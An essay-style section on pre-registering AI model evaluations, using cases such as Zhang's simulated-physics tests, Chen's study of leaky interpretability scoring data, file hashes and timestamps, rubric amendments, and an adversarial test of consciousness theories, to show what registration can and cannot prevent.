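Without the rule, an evaluator could reasonably have concluded from Aristotle's world that GPT was the better grader and let it settle later disputes. That would have given the wrong verdict in 10 of 12 cases in the next world. The rule avoided this because it didn't depend on which grader looked better at the time. However, it covered only disagreements, so any mistake that both graders made remained in the scores. Zhang had also set the limit to allow for ordinary disagreement on borderline cases. An evaluator who copies it should plan for the human review, because it may be needed every time.

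Registration also kept a wrong prediction on record. Zhang had expected models in Decay World to fail most often by inventing a hidden substance, such as energy, that was really decaying. Only one of the eight failures at the first stage was of this kind. The most common mistake, made in four of the eight, was missing that a single rate applied to everything. Without the prediction in the locked file, Zhang could easily have presented the more common mistake as the expected one.

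### Wording the outcomes beforehand

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) fixed the possible conclusions in advance, as well as the tests. The study is about interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model. Researchers often have a language model describe what a feature (a pattern of activity inside another model) responds to. They score the description by how well a second model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

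Chen found that the test data gave away many of the answers. In one large collection, the examples where a feature was active almost always had a mark on the middle token. A rule that checked only for this mark, without reading the description, had a balanced accuracy of 98 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the language models that had read it. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, because the collection didn't store them.)

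This leak might have changed which features ranked highest. Before testing this, Chen wrote down what would count as harm: the scores from the leaky data would have to correlate more strongly with the leak than with scores from clean data, by a margin that chance couldn't easily explain. The correlation was 0.51 with the leak and 0.73 with the clean scores, so Chen reported "ranking harm not shown", although evidence of harm would have made a more striking paper.

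In a comparison that Chen labels as added after the registered test, the average score dropped from 0.48 on the leaky data to 0.33 on the clean data. Without a registered plan, someone could have presented this drop as the main evidence of harm. The registered test covered only 49 features and one scoring model, which limits its conclusion, and nobody knows whether it would have detected a partial change in the ranking.

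Another of Chen's tests compared Jev, a commercial scoring model, with GPT-4's published predictions for 400 neurons. Chen chose the main test and worded its possible outcomes after a pilot on 40 neurons but before the full run. Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160, which matched the outcome worded "significantly higher". On a second measure, which uses only rank order, the full version of Jev had no clear lead. A version with fewer scoring levels did worse than GPT-4. Chen had also planned for this unfavourable outcome and reported it.

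An unplanned analysis then showed that about 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead in the main result came from telling active passages from inactive ones, and only 0.010 from finding the right words within a passage. The registered wording was accurate, but a reader who saw only that wording might well have thought that Jev was much better at locating words. Registering the wording in advance stopped Chen from exaggerating the result, and the unplanned analysis explained it.

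### What a timestamp can prove

Public registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted record when they receive a plan, so outsiders don't have to rely on the evaluator's word that the plan came before the evaluation. The Open Science Framework also lets researchers keep a plan hidden until they are ready to publish it, so an evaluator can register confidential test questions without showing them to the developers of the models being tested.

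A file hash lets the evaluator keep the plan entirely private. A program converts the file into a short string of characters, the hash, and changing even one comma produces a different hash. If the evaluator publishes the hash now and the file later, anyone can rerun the program and check that the two match. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since someone made the hash, but not when they made it.

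Zhang stored a hash in each plan and marked the locked version in Git, a system that records successive versions of files. An automatic check blocks any edit that doesn't match the hash, which protects well against accidental or careless changes. It is weaker evidence that nobody changed a plan deliberately, because the owner of a repository can edit a plan, calculate a new hash and rewrite the history with earlier dates. There is no sign that Zhang did this, but when only the author holds the hash, readers must still rely on the author's honesty, which registration was supposed to make unnecessary.

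An independent timestamp is an easy way to show that the plan existed by a given date. The evaluator sends a hash of the plan to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the plan, and the evaluator can't change the date afterwards.

Even then, the evaluator may have filed more than one plan. The insurance company could timestamp four plans on the same day, one for each way of combining its two graders' verdicts, and later reveal only the one that gave the verdict it wanted, with a genuine timestamp. This is much easier to spot in a public registry that lists everything an organisation has filed than in a set of private hashes.

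A timestamp also can't prove that the results didn't already exist. Someone could finish an evaluation and then register a plan that fits the results. Carro and colleagues think that outside feedback discourages this, because if a reviewer requests even a small change to the plan, the finished results no longer fit it. Registering a plan for the next model before its release is stronger protection, since the release date is public.

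Setting a criterion in advance also doesn't make it sound. The 53 per cent bar for the food diaries was recorded in time but was still too low. One of Chen's registered criteria had a different fault. Chen trained a small model on the leaky data to predict where features were active, and wanted to know whether it relied on the leak instead of the descriptions. Under the registered criterion, the model would count as relying on the leak if it kept at least half its score when its description was blank. It kept only 12 per cent, so by this criterion it hadn't relied on the leak.

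But the model had never seen a blank description in training, so its result may only reflect the unfamiliar input. When Chen trained the same kind of model with no descriptions at all, it reached 83 per cent of the original's score. A model could therefore get most of the score without descriptions, which the registered criterion had failed to show. Chen reports both results, and the second is clearly the better guide.

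### How many evaluators do this?

Several organisations recommend or use pre-registration, but it is hard to measure how common the practice is. According to Carro and colleagues, the AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it pre-registers evaluations to speed up its work while maintaining quality. They also cite 2025 recommendations that describe pre-registration as a gold standard, but note that such guidance gives few details on how to do it.

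Carro and colleagues looked at recent safety reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found very little about why each company had chosen its benchmarks, or whether it had run others and left them out. The companies may have careful internal plans, but readers can't check the reports against plans that haven't been published.

Five of the six examples in *PREP-Eval* apply the protocol to studies that other researchers had already carried out, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none of them shows the protocol in normal use. They are useful as templates and for spotting what the older studies left out, but they can't show whether a team that registers a plan first makes better decisions, or how much extra work it has to do. The project's website, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, describes plans for a collection of sample evaluations, which would be more informative if it included some that teams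 had registered before they knew the results.

Counting entries in a documentation scheme such as Evaluation Cards would be an uncertain way to measure how often evaluations are pre-registered. A blank entry for pre-registration might mean that nobody registered a plan or that nobody filled in the form. A plan also belongs to a particular evaluation rather than to a benchmark, so one team could register a plan for using a benchmark while another ran the same benchmark without one.

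### Adapting a plan to a new model

The most practical objection is that evaluators can't set every rule before they have seen the model. A new model may not follow the required answer format, may need a different prompt, or may give good answers that the rubric doesn't cover. If the insurance company's rubric requires the word "excess" and the model writes "deductible", graders who follow the rubric exactly will fail answers that customers can understand.

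Pilot items solve much of this problem. The company can try the model on 20 spare questions, notice the word "deductible", correct the rubric and register the corrected version before running the 100 that count. The spare questions have to stay out of the final score. Chen's comparison of Jev and GPT-4 included the 40 pilot neurons in its total of 400, but Chen also reported the result without them, and Jev still did better on 232 of the remaining 360.

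Pilots help less with rare problems. If a model gives an unexpected kind of answer to 2 per cent of questions, a pilot of 20 questions will include no such answers about two times in three. The company would then discover the problem during the real test, when any change to the rubric could affect the verdict.

A plan can cover some of these surprises with a general rule. Thomas and colleagues registered that they would rerun an unreadable output once, drop it if it was still unreadable, and exclude a model if more than half its outputs were unusable. The rule settled how to treat Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which gave no usable set of results on either task, but it may have distorted other results. The highest figure in the food diaries, 62.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, works out at 39 of 62 readable answers, so the rule removed the other 38 of 100. Nobody knows what the missing answers would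 have been, so dropping that many can produce a false result.

For anything else, the company can amend the plan and keep a log. A useful entry gives the date, the old rule, the new rule, the reason and, most importantly, what the person making the change had already seen. Chen, for example, threw out a first version of the clean data because the active words were bunched near the ends of the passages. Nobody had scored it yet, so the decision couldn't have favoured a particular result.

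Zhang made a more consequential change. In the first round on the world where force produces speed, GPT-5.5 stated the right laws but failed every attempt because it organised them badly. Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of laws with explicit links between them, then locked the new version and ran the test again. The share of well-organised answers doubled. The published headline scores come from the new prompt.

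This amendment was reasonable, since a model that can organise its answer when asked does have the skill. But the first round's results had prompted it, and it raised the overall pass rate in both of the worlds where Zhang tried it. It is acceptable because both versions are still available under separate labels, so readers can see how the models perform without the extra instruction in the first round and with it in the second.

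The insurance company should likewise report both scores whenever it amends the rubric after the results are in. Suppose the pass mark is 65. The model fails with 62 under the registered rubric but passes with 68 once "deductible" counts. The amendment looks sound here, but the company can't simply adopt the higher score. As with a corrected answer key, it has to regrade every model's answers, including those that passed.

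The plan can name in advance the person who decides whether an amendment is justified. If the company chooses this adjudicator only after a dispute arises, it can pick someone whose opinion it already knows. The adjudicator shouldn't be the project lead, who has a stake in the result. In the "deductible" case, the adjudicator could see a few of the affected answers, without the model's name or its total, and rule on whether the word is an acceptable substitute. This removes the temptation to choose the ruling that produces a pass. The ruling would still be subjective, since another adjudicator might decide that British customers won't know the word.

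Registration also takes time. Carro and colleagues reply that it mostly brings forward work that evaluators would have to do anyway, and that discovering a shortage of test items before collecting data wastes less effort than discovering it afterwards. That is true of the analysis plan, but less so of the continuous record-keeping, which they admit makes their protocol more resource-intensive than some alternatives. They advise against using it for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with well-established rules. The protocol is most useful when the result will serve as evidence for someone who has reason to doubt the evaluator.

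### When both sides had agreed on the test

Even a careful plan can leave people arguing about what the results mean. The Cogitate Consortium, a large group of neuroscientists, tested two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Leading supporters of each theory helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand on what their theory predicted. The consortium registered the predictions, and researchers who weren't committed to either theory collected the data.

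Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a highly interconnected structure, which its supporters place mainly at the back. The experiment recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. If the workspace theory was right, activity at the front should have surged when an image disappeared as well as when it appeared. If integrated information theory was right, areas at the back should have stayed synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

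For the most part, neither happened, but other predictions did better. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory had predicted, and the front and the visual areas showed some synchronisation, as the workspace theory had predicted. The consortium concluded that the results supported parts of both theories and seriously challenged important claims of each.

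After registration, nobody could plausibly claim that a theory had never made a prediction, or that its opponents had invented the test. But a supporter of the workspace theory could still say that people may not have consciously noticed the image disappear, and a supporter of integrated information theory could say that the recordings covered too little of the back of the brain to rule out synchronisation. These replies might be correct, but they would have been more convincing if the plan had listed them as reasons to call the result inconclusive.

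Other scientists questioned whether the predictions tested the theories. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested particular theorists' predictions, which didn't follow from the theory's core ideas. If so, a failed prediction need not refute the theory, and a successful one would do little to support it.

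The same dispute could arise over the insurance company's model. The company and the supplier might agree on 100 questions, a rubric and a pass mark. If the model then failed, the supplier could still object that real customers ask follow-up questions, which the test didn't allow. The objection may be fair, but the supplier could have raised it before the test. Before registering the plan, the company could ask the supplier to write down what a score below 65 would show about the model, and which faults in the test would make that score meaningless.
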